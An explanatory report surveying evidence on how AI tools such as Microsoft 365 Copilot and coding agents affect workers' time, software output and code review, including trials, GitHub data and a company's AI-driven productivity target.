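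Meeting time did not fall, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Those offered the tool spent about five minutes a week more in Teams meetings than the comparison group, but the difference could be due to chance. The margin of error rules out a cut of more than about a minute a week. People with Copilot were very slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early.

Documents by a single author took as long as before, but those that colleagues had also worked on, which took 12 days on average, were ready about three days sooner when their main author used Copilot regularly. This is the only sign that the tool sped up work passing between people. The finding comes from 1,910 workers and does not appear in the summary of the November version.

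### Did people change only what they could change alone?

Dillon and colleagues consider two possible reasons why email time fell and meeting time did not. First, a tool that makes meetings more useful, for instance by taking notes, may lead people to hold more of them, which cancels out any time saved. Second, workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they can shorten a weekly meeting only if everyone who attends agrees.

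The researchers favour coordination as the explanation. They argue that if workers had been using meetings differently, the kinds of meetings they attended should have changed, but these hardly did. In firms where more of the staff used Copilot, users also turned to it relatively more often in Teams, which suggests that it is more useful in meetings when several people have it.

The trial contains a rough test of this idea. If coordination was the obstacle, people whose close colleagues also had Copilot should have changed more. The researchers split participants by the share of close colleagues with access and found no significant difference, in meetings or anywhere else. They conclude that larger changes need a plan from the firm, not just a few more licences in the team. The same result could also be evidence against the coordination explanation. The test was too weak to decide between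 these readings, because even in the half with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an analysis of the first 56 firms by Dillon, Jaffe and others, gives more support to the idea that meetings expand. They found that Copilot significantly lengthened meeting time in as many firms as it significantly shortened it, so an average of zero could hide real changes in both directions. But chance alone would produce about three significant results among 56 firms, split between increases and decreases, so the pattern means little unless there were many more than three.

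A simpler explanation is that the AI models of 2023 were good at summarising and drafting text, which is most of what email involves, but could do little for a meeting beyond taking notes. In that case, a firm that gave Copilot to everybody would still have had the same meetings. The lottery shows that Copilot cut email time but not meeting time. The researchers' explanation for why meetings did not change is an interpretation.

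### Time saved and work produced

The November version reports no detectable change in the quantity or mix of people's tasks, which is weaker than finding that output stayed the same. Someone who saved 1.4 hours in a 40-hour week and spent them all on equally productive work would produce about 3.6% more. In the May version, people offered Copilot completed about 4% more documents as main author than the comparison group, with a margin of error from 2% fewer to 10% more. The trial therefore could not show whether workers turned all of their saved time into extra documents or none of it.

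The logs also don't measure the value of each document. A clear report that settles an argument and a padded one that nobody reads both count as one completed document. Firms may have gained something the logs didn't record if Copilot improved people's writing, or lost something if it filled colleagues' inboxes with longer messages.

Some of the measured saving in email time could be work that moved elsewhere. Copilot has a separate chat window where people can ask about their messages without opening them, and time spent there may not appear as email time.

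These figures describe a tool in its first year. Copilot in 2024 answered requests one at a time, while newer agents can carry out a task over many steps. Better tools may save more time on email and help with work that the first version barely touched, but the trial gives no basis for estimating either effect. The limits of giving access only to individuals are easier to predict, since a firm that gives better tools to scattered volunteers in 2026 will still have to persuade the rest of the team before it can change a meeting.

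### British civil servants with the same assistant

Several British government departments have run their own Copilot trials. They mostly asked people to estimate the time they saved. These estimates cover all their tasks but depend on memory and enthusiasm.

The largest trial gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, and 82% of users did not want to give the tool up. The trial had no comparison group. Respondents estimated their savings by choosing from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the evaluators used the midpoint of each range, except the top one, which they counted as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and 2% of them had never used Copilot, while about a fifth of all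 licence holders had not used it in the previous month. People who benefited less from the tool were probably less likely to respond.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, examined its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The evaluation covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers. Usage records show an average of 72 Copilot actions per person over 63 working days, just over one a day. If other departments used the tool as little, a saving of 26 minutes a day would mean more than 20 minutes saved per action, which is plausible for drafting a report but not for summarising an email.

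About 300 people kept diaries of their Copilot use. The evaluators counted time as lost when someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot made it possible, which is an unusual and sensible correction. People still saved a little time on most kinds of task, though scheduling and making images took longer. The department found no evidence that these savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without the tool had not noticed any improvement. But it interviewed only six such colleagues, and a gain of a few per cent would be hard for anyone to notice.

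The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that those with Copilot finished their slides more than seven minutes sooner, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. This illustrates how checking can use up the time saved, but the group was too small to measure how often it does.

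The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial* (2026) did include people without the tool. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 3,549 staff, and evaluators surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users (Smith, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*). A statistical comparison estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. Staff reported spending that time on work they considered more valuable, such as planning and project delivery. The trial left out jobcentres (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), where the department could have counted how many claimants each person helped.

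The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its roles. It adjusted the time savings people reported for uneven use and for bias in who answers surveys, and estimated that Copilot saved 2 to 3% of the working week, or about an hour, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

| Trial | Basis of the estimate | Minutes saved per person per week |
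|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Survey of users | 130 |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Surveys of users and non-users | 95 |
| Microsoft, 66 firms | Email logs of everyone offered the tool | 84 |
| HMRC | Reports from randomly chosen staff, adjusted for bias | 60 |

The Microsoft figure covers only email, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the estimates that rely least on enthusiastic volunteers are the lowest, and a reasonable summary is that this generation of Copilot saved the average licence holder an hour to an hour and a half a week, or 2.5 to 4% of a working week. That saving is useful, but small enough that it could easily fail to show up in a firm's output per hour.

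### A lottery among teams

None of these trials randomised whole teams, so none can show what happens when everyone in a meeting has the assistant and the team can reorganise around it. Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so data from eight teammates give researchers less information than data from eight unrelated workers. If teams have m members and a share r of the variation in output is between teams, a trial that randomises whole teams needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many participants as one that randomises individuals to reach the same precision.

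If the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group is 0.2, a trial that randomised teams of eight would need about 17,000 people, 2.4 times as many as Microsoft's trial, to match its precision. With departments of fifty, it would need about 77,000. Researchers would also need a count of finished work, such as claims settled or letters answered. The British government handed out 20,000 licences in the last quarter of 2024, which would have been more than enough for the trial with teams of eight if it had chosen the teams by lottery.

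## Coding tools on GitHub: far more code, slightly more released software

The Copilot trials recorded how long office workers spent on email, but not what they produced in the time they saved. GitHub keeps a fuller record of programmers' work, logging each change to a public project from the first edit to the version that users download. Researchers can therefore measure how much of a gain in coding speed remains at each later step. Demirer and colleagues did this for more than 100,000 developers, using activity records up to March 2026.

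Developers save their changes as commits, group them into pull requests for review, and occasionally package a project's repository (its files and their history) as a release. The researchers treat this as a chain of six steps: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases.

### Finding each adopter a match

The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022 under the name Copilot (a different product from the office assistant), suggests code as a developer types. Supervised agents, which spread from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, which followed in May 2025, work on a task alone on a remote computer and submit a pull request for somebody to review.

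Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential records of who used Copilot and when. For other companies' tools, the researchers relied on traces in public projects. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, so they treated the date of a developer's first edit to such a file as the date of adoption.

Developers often try a new tool when they are starting new work, so their activity would have risen anyway. To allow for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier, and had made as similar a number of commits as possible over the previous 11 weeks. They compared each person's weekly work with that person's average over those 11 weeks, then subtracted the match's change from the adopter's.

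They took the comparison group from a year earlier because many developers in 2025 probably used AI without leaving any public trace, and the few who did not use it may have been less active. But if developers in general became busier between 2024 and 2025 for some other reason, the estimates include that increase too.

The placebo tests give some idea of how large such errors are. The researchers ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, and on Docker, a tool that reproduces a developer's working environment on another machine. Activity jumped in the first weeks after people adopted either one, then fell back. Half a year later, commits were 14% higher among GitHub Pro subscribers, which could be chance, and 23% higher among Docker users, compared with 109% higher for supervised agents. Docker may well make developers more productive, so 23% is a cautious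 upper limit on how much of the 109% comes from busy people adopting tools.

The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The analysis of agents ends in early February 2026, so only people who adopted by early September 2025 had reached week 21. The figures therefore describe the agents of late 2025. The effect was growing, and among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply once Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

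### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the estimated rise at each step, in percent. The last column adds up the other three.

| Step | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,630 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 150 |
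| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | 30 |

The well-known figures of 180%, 50% and 30% are sums of separate estimates. Nobody followed one group of developers through all three generations, and the people in the autocomplete column signed up in 2022. If the gains multiply instead of adding, the totals become about 280% for commits and 33% for releases, which widens the gap but doesn't change the conclusion.

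Results varied widely by product. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Users of GitHub's supervised agent made 43% more commits, and users of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more under their own names, but neither group's releases rose measurably. These figures are a poor guide to which product is best, because early users of Claude Code may have been more skilled.

These are also averages of individual percentages, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who made roughly three quarters of all commits. Weighted by commits, the gain is about 70%. In a further check, the 10% of developers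 with the most past commits gained only 12%, and the 10% with the most past releases gained nothing. A company whose output depends on its busiest programmers should expect a gain closer to these figures than to 180%.

The release figure is the least certain in the table. Each week, the researchers counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks put out at least one release. A release with three times as many new features still counts as one. They also had to exclude anyone with no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, leaving 7,335 of the 57,377 adopters of GitHub's autonomous agent. The estimate therefore omits people who released their first program thanks to an agent. For these reasons, the true gain could be larger than 30%.

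The true effect could also be smaller. Docker users' releases rose by 12%, more than half of the 20% rise for supervised agents. Docker contains no AI, yet its users also changed 183% more lines of code, so they show the same steep fall from code to releases. Some of that fall must come from how these measures behave whenever a developer becomes busier. If we subtract the Docker figures from those for supervised agents, the gain is 86% for commits and 8% for releases. This correction widens the gap between writing and releasing code, but the exact figures for commits and releases are not very reliable.

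### How well can code replace human effort?

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. How much of a gain in one step reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, having more of either input can make up for a shortage of the other.

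Let X be the work arriving from the previous step and H the human effort added at this one, and set both to 1 before the tool arrives. Output is

Y = [θ × X^ρ + (1 − θ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the weight on the incoming work. Suppose the weights are equal (θ = 0.5) and σ is 0.25, the value the researchers estimate. Then ρ is −3. If X doubles and H stays the same, X^ρ is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5625, and output rises 21%, to 1.21. If the amount of code, X, grows without limit, X^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and output approaches 1.26, an increase of only 26%.

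The same calculation with other elasticities shows how much depends on this one number.

| Elasticity | Incoming work doubles | Incoming work without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

Elasticities of 0.5 and 1 imply similar results when a tool doubles the incoming work, but very different results when a tool makes code almost effortless to produce. People who agree about what AI has done so far can therefore disagree widely about what much stronger AI will do.

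The researchers fitted the model to the autocomplete figures because autocomplete helps only with the first step. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work. With those values, unlimited code would raise the next step's output by 59%, but the gain would shrink to about 9% by the last of the five steps code passes through to become a release. Autocomplete users changed 3.3 times as many lines and released 10% more, which is about the most this model allows from writing code faster.

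I would not rely heavily on the 0.25, and the researchers themselves call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive. The model assumes that human effort at the later steps stays fixed, but a developer who saves time writing code could spend it on testing. The fit also starts from the 228% rise in lines of code. GitHub Pro subscribers, who got no AI, changed 179% more lines in the same period, though with a very wide margin of error. If much of the 228% came from busy people adopting tools rather than from the tools themselves, the model exaggerates how much of the gain is lost at the later steps.

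### O-rings and weak links

An earlier version of this idea is the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, making a product takes many tasks, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it, so improving one task helps more when the others are done well. If ten tasks each succeed 99% of the time, the product works 90% of the time. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the product works only 60% of the time, and making one of the ten tasks perfect raises that to 63%.

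Charles Jones used the term "weak links" in 2011 to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A factory with good machines produces little if the electricity keeps failing. Jones has since applied the argument to AI. If machines take over, at no cost, tasks that account for a share s of spending, output rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If s is a fifth, the gain is at most 25%. Amdahl's law has the same limit, and the formula above matches it exactly when the elasticity is 0.5.

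In Kremer's model, a 5% improvement in one task's success rate raises the success rate of the whole product by 5%, however many other tasks there are. In the weak-links model, part of the gain is lost, and larger gains lose a larger share. The GitHub figures fit the weak-links model much better, since three times as much code came with only 10% more releases. Kremer's model is more useful for thinking about faulty code, where one bad change can stop a release.

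### When tools take over the later steps

Under both theories, the gain is limited only while some step still depends on people working at their old speed. The usual argument is that the limit rises as tools take over more steps, and the GitHub data partly support this. Pull requests rose by 11% with autocomplete, by 65% with supervised agents and by a further 72% with autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves. In the fitted model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%, because pull requests have only two more steps to pass.

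Code review follows the pull request, and companies have already automated parts of it, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026. At Google, the author of an average change spends about an hour working on it between requesting review and final submission. Google has given tens of thousands of its developers a system that comments on code automatically, and another that proposes the edits a reviewer asks for. Meta built a tool that writes tests for existing code and discards any that fail to run, give unreliable results or check nothing new. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests it recommended.

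The objection is that when one AI writes a change and another approves it, nobody has independent evidence that the change works, particularly if both make the same kinds of mistake. Bhati proposes that companies match the checks to the risk, so that a documentation fix goes straight through and a change to the payment system gets separate tests, a security scan and review by a person who understands it. People would still set the pace for risky changes, so in the model's terms the limit on output would depend on the share of work that is risky, which none of these studies measures.

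### Do developers know how fast they are?

Most firms lack records like GitHub's, or do not use them, and instead ask their developers how much the tools help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, tested how reliable such impressions are. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they regularly worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

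The trial used the tools of February to June 2025, so it is weak evidence about what agents do now. Its lasting finding is the gap of 43 percentage points between forecast and result. Other developers gained from even older tools. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task in the summer of 2024 and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The Google engineers worked on a set task, while the developers in the 2025 trial worked on code they knew very well, which leaves less for an assistant to add.

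METR began repeating its study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the newcomers, though neither result was clearly different from zero. In February, METR (2026) explained why it did not trust these figures. Some developers had stayed away because they would not work without AI, and others had probably done so because the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not tell how long each task had taken.

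Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, just over half. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that developers in early 2026 were gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, found a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits the explanation, but researchers cannot measure the savings on tasks that developers never submitted.

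Without AI, however, the developer in the example might never have spent 20 hours on the tenth task, because it was not worth 20 hours. METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times faster. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked.

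A researcher might use AI to build, in one hour, a data display that would have taken 20 hours by hand, and spend the other 39 hours of the week as usual. The researcher has then done 59 hours of work in a 40-hour week, a speed-up of almost 1.5 times. But if the display is worth only two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, the value of the week's work has risen by 2.5%. Both figures are correct, but an employer cares mainly about the rise in value.

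Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people the researchers emailed replied, and enthusiasts are probably more likely to answer. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed their work had become at least ten times more valuable. Only two had public work that METR could check, and both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

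### More software, but not more use of it

There is a similar gap in software markets between making more and making something people want. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, Android's app store, new apps recovered from a long decline, rising from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that total use of the new apps and extensions, measured by ratings or downloads, was flat or falling.

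The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, but the number of apps that found an audience may still have grown. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number that finds one rises by a third. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that the extra apps did not help customers find software that suits them better. They reason that such apps would have attracted at least a small audience. The totals do show that customers gave new apps no more attention than before, so the same attention is now spread over many more apps.

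More recent figures suggest the same. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 16.5 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. They also describe the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications meant to compete with Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and other well-known products. The project grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days, and at least 61% of its commits listed an AI as co-author. The typical application was half ready for real work, according to the project's own plans, and nobody yet knows how long the rest will take.

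App stores miss the demand for in-house tools, because companies have no reason to publish software they build for their own staff. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the function with coding agents. A 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggests that most in-house tools are small. Of 13,338 people who built software in-house, 77% made small scripts and 19% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

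National statistics show no shift from buying software to building it in-house. American firms' in-house software fell from 14.0% of all software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But Malo and colleagues point out that statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the developers who write it. If the same programmers on the same salaries build twice as many useful tools, the recorded investment does not change.

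## A software company told to double its output with AI

The GitHub study followed individual developers wherever they worked. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a single company that bought AI tools for everybody, set an output target and changed how colleagues check the work. The unnamed mid-sized company has several hundred engineers and sells customer-support software to other businesses.

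In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed staff a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records of tool use and of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

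### Ten months to double

In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after the email, the figure was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more, so new hires do not explain the rise.

The email itself had little effect. In the simplest model, pull requests rose by about 10% after the announcement, apart from any effect of a developer's own AI use, but that rise disappears once the model accounts for how much each developer had used the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and developers who went on to use it more gained more. Spending on Claude Code, which became the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request.

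### How much of the doubling came from AI

Developers adopted AI at different times, so He and colleagues could use difference-in-differences to compare each person's output before and after adoption. This comparison excludes any response to the email that all developers had in common. The result depends a good deal on the method.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
|---|---|
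| Whole company, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| AI users at their April 2026 level of use, allowing for the monthly trend | 1.46 |
| Average step when a developer adopts AI, allowing for the monthly trend | 1.22 |
| Average step, compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted | 1.14 to 1.18 |

He and his colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. They conclude that AI's effect lies between about 1.5, if AI caused none of the company-wide trend, and 2.09, if it caused all of it.

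The lower end of that range, 1.46, is less certain than it looks because it depends on the assumption that heavier use causes higher output. People who ship more code also generate more AI-written code. The heaviest quarter of users tripled their output from the first month, average users gained 5 to 26%, and light users gained nothing, but some of the heavy users may have had more work to do. The average gain also did not rise steadily over time. It was 32% three months after adoption, 27% after six and 41% after nine.

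Other problems push the estimate down. Of the 113 developers with no record of using the tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as written by AI. Treating them as users raises the estimates. The data are compatible with a gain of 15% to 100%, and 46% is a reasonable middle estimate.

Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 leaves a factor of 1.43, an increase shared by users and non-users that came mostly in early 2026. Better models, AI tools the company did not log, machine reviewers and the approaching deadline could all have contributed. *The AI engineering productivity gap*, by LinearB, which sells engineering analytics, analyses 2.7 million pull requests. It reports that developers with very high AI use merged 2.3 times as much code in May 2026 as in June 2025, while those who used no AI merged about the same amount. If non-users elsewhere were not speeding up, the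 shared increase at this company probably had a local cause, such as unlogged AI use or the doubling target.

### New code and old code

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The older code includes a core that the company began writing in 2012. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of age. Still, the difference fits METR's finding that experienced developers were slower with early-2025 tools on mature projects they knew well. This difference is bad news for large organisations, which tend to have a lot of old code.

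Seniority mattered less. Junior and mid-level engineers gained 27%, senior engineers 42%, and engineers one rank above senior 39%, but these differences could be due to chance. Managers gained 86%, probably because many of them had been writing little code and AI let them return to coding.

### Three times the code, the same careful reading

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because each developer submitted more and there were more developers. The number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each one doubled. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, which commented on 19% of pull requests before the change and 84% after it. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

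Combining those shares with the growth in volume shows roughly where the extra work went.

| What a human reviewer did | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but their silent approvals doubled. It seems that each reviewer could read only a fixed amount of code carefully, and that the extra code went through without careful reading.

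The delays fit this account. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same author. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, though that threshold had fallen by early 2026. For changes that a person had commented on, it was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at 114 and was still 73 in 2026. The company became faster by sending a smaller share of its work through the slow queue, which is consistent with the queue formula for a busy reviewer.

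### A bottleneck relieved, or a safeguard lost?

Faults did not visibly increase, which is the best evidence that the company lost little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After submitting AI-written code, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely, by about the same margin, to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. Reviewers were already approving half of all changes without comment in early 2025, so some of the human review the company gave up may have been a formality.

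These measures are coarse. A change is reversed only when somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold in the researchers' model, faster than the 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

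Rare, expensive failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month, 3,000 of them without human review, and skipping review raises each change's chance of causing a serious outage by one in 10,000. The company would have about three extra outages in ten months. Those outages could cost more than the reviewing time saved, but they would barely change the share of changes that are reversed, and managers might put them down to bad luck.

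Review also spreads knowledge of the code and makes somebody accountable for it, and reversal rates measure neither. The company probably did relieve a bottleneck for routine changes, but nobody yet knows what it lost by doing so. It could find out by randomly assigning low-risk changes to either a human reviewer or a machine alone, then comparing outages and repair times over a year or more.

### When the count becomes the target

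When writing code took effort, the number of pull requests was a tolerable measure of output, because an engineer who submitted more had usually done more. AI weakens that link because it can produce a plausible change in minutes. Setting a target for pull requests weakens it further by rewarding people for the count itself. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

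The researchers looked for signs that developers had gamed the number. The obvious trick, splitting one change into several, would have made pull requests smaller, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Work on new features grew faster than maintenance work.

These findings make crude cheating unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the extra work was valuable. An AI tool writes a long change almost as easily as a short one, so larger pull requests could just mean wordier code. A developer could also meet the target honestly by building features that nobody had thought worth building before. He and his colleagues had no release records or sales figures, so they could not say what customers got.

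Targets for using AI are worse, because they reward an input. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Amazon has since had to discourage overuse. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated*, reports that in October 2026 Amazon was telling software engineers to stop "tokenmaxxing", or using AI for its own sake, as the company's consumption of AI surged.

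One alternative is to weigh each change by the work it represents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. This method handles padding and splitting better than a raw count, but like the speed-ups that developers reported to METR, it measures effort saved and not the value of the result.

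### What reviewers elsewhere say

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy code review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

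Of the developers who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding and 22% found it easier. Their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before, according to 47%, while 19% said this happened less often. Developers submitting code were more often unable to explain their own changes. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned being expected to merge three pull requests a week.

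AI review had not solved the problem. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most thought it made their reviewing faster and better. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers are the first to turn to AI, so the survey does not show that AI review fails. It does cast doubt on the idea that buying it is enough. The mid-sized company used AI review but also let many changes through without human review.

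Respondents were less likely than before to complain that a pull request lacked a useful description, perhaps because AI now writes one. Only 9% of those invited replied, and people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to reply. Among remedies that did not involve AI tools, respondents most often chose having authors review their own changes before sending them to anyone else, which moves some of the work back to the person who saved the time.

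The most alarming figures come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers over the two years to March 2026 and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16%, median time in review by 441%, and pull requests merged without any review by 31%. The last figure is a relative rise, so if 10% of changes had skipped review before, about 13% did afterwards.

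Even this may be too high. Treude and Baltes (2026) point out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that developers have begun reviewing changes inside their conversations with coding agents, which leaves no trace on the pull request. A researcher who looks only at pull requests would count these changes as unreviewed.

Faros AI also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 243%, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that monthly incidents rose by 58%. With 16% more merges per developer and a steady number of developers, incidents per merge would have risen by about 36%. Both incident figures could be right only if total merges fell by more than half. The figures may come from different sets of companies, or a few teams with very few merges may have inflated the average. There is also no comparison group. The finding that reviews took longer agrees with the other evidence, but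 the more than threefold rise in incidents per pull request needs better support.

An earlier Faros AI report, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), found a larger rise in merged pull requests. Across more than 10,000 developers, merges had risen by 98% and review time by 91%, with no change in how much their organisations delivered. Faros AI thinks the later rise in merges was smaller because reviewers had become a tighter bottleneck, but the two reports covered different companies, which could explain the difference just as well.

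### Features, profits and jobs

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked beyond merged code. Using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, another engineering analytics company, they compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%. The number of finished tasks, which the firms' tracking software counts once the code is live, did not rise measurably, and neither did the number of completed projects. The data rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

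That contradicts Faros AI, which found that large features completed per developer rose by 66%. The Harvard estimate deserves more weight because it subtracts the change at other firms. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would hide a gain. They trace the loss to review, which took longer and more often ended in requests for changes. Total employment did not change either, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their averages include firms whose staff barely used the agents, so a company that pushes as hard as the one with the doubling target could do better.

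Meta, which owns Facebook, considered cutting some teams by up to 60% and having AI agents do much of the work, according to a Reuters investigation in August 2026. TechSpot's summary of the investigation says that changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while improvements that reached users rose far less. The two measures may cover partly different work, since better infrastructure can take time to help people outside the company. Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg had cancelled a second round, planned for November, the evening before.

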